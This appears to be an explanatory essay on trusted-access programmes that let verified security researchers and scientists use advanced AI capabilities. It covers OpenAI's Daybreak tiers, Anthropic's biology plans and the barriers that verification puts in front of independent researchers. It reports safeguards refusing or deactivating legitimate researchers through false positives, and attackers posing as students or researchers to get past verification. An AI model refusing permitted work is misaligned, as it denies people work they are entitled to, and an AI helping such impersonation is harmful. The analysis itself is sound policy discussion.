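OpenAI's main remedy for security researchers is to verify them before they make requests. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says defenders should have broad access to advanced capabilities, but that access should grow with trust and safeguards. The company's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which later became part of a set of security products called Daybreak, gives approved users fewer refusals for authorised defensive work.

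Individuals and organisations can both apply to the programme. Approval isn't automatic, and OpenAI considers identity, risk and intended use. It may also ask applicants about their organisation, security skills and planned defensive work. Individuals must also meet requirements for their subscription, account security and identity check. Among these, OpenAI lists hardware security keys, which are small devices that confirm a login.

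Daybreak has two levels of access. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* recommends that most company teams start with Daybreak Blue, which covers approved defensive work inside the organisation. Daybreak Red is for more advanced work and requires separate approval. A hospital's security team is a good candidate for Blue because it can describe its employer and the servers it protects.

Students and independent researchers can apply, but they may find it harder to provide convincing evidence. A student who examines her own router has no security department to vouch for her and no client to confirm that she has permission. She may also have to pay for a suitable subscription and a security key. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* offers critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers subsidised access, but does not mention students or independent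 researchers.

Researchers can still lose access by mistake after a company has verified them. In *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, an independent security researcher wrote that OpenAI had deactivated his account although it had approved him for trusted access and his work had not changed. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), another user reported losing Daybreak Blue because of a technical problem that OpenAI confirmed. When he repeated the verification, the system classified him as ineligible, and support staff said they could not restore the earlier result. Both reports come from the users themselves, but the second suggests that it may help if companies keep a previous approval valid while they investigate an error.

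Anthropic wants to rely on verified access for biology too. In its September report, it argues that a classifier can't reliably identify users' intent in highly technical work that can serve both medicine and weapons. It concludes that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, which would consider evidence about the account and the institution. In the report's conclusions, Anthropic doesn't specify exactly who would qualify.

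Relying on institutional evidence would exclude some legitimate scientists, such as an independent biologist with no institution to name, and admit some people whose work still worries the company, such as the influenza researcher, who appeared to work at a credible institution. Affiliation can also make harmless work look suspicious. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity connected with state institutions it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

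Attackers can also pose as the people verified access is meant to help. In February 2026, Anthropic said that attackers most often exploited its routes for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, and that it had strengthened verification for all three. Genuine students, researchers and founders therefore have to provide more evidence.
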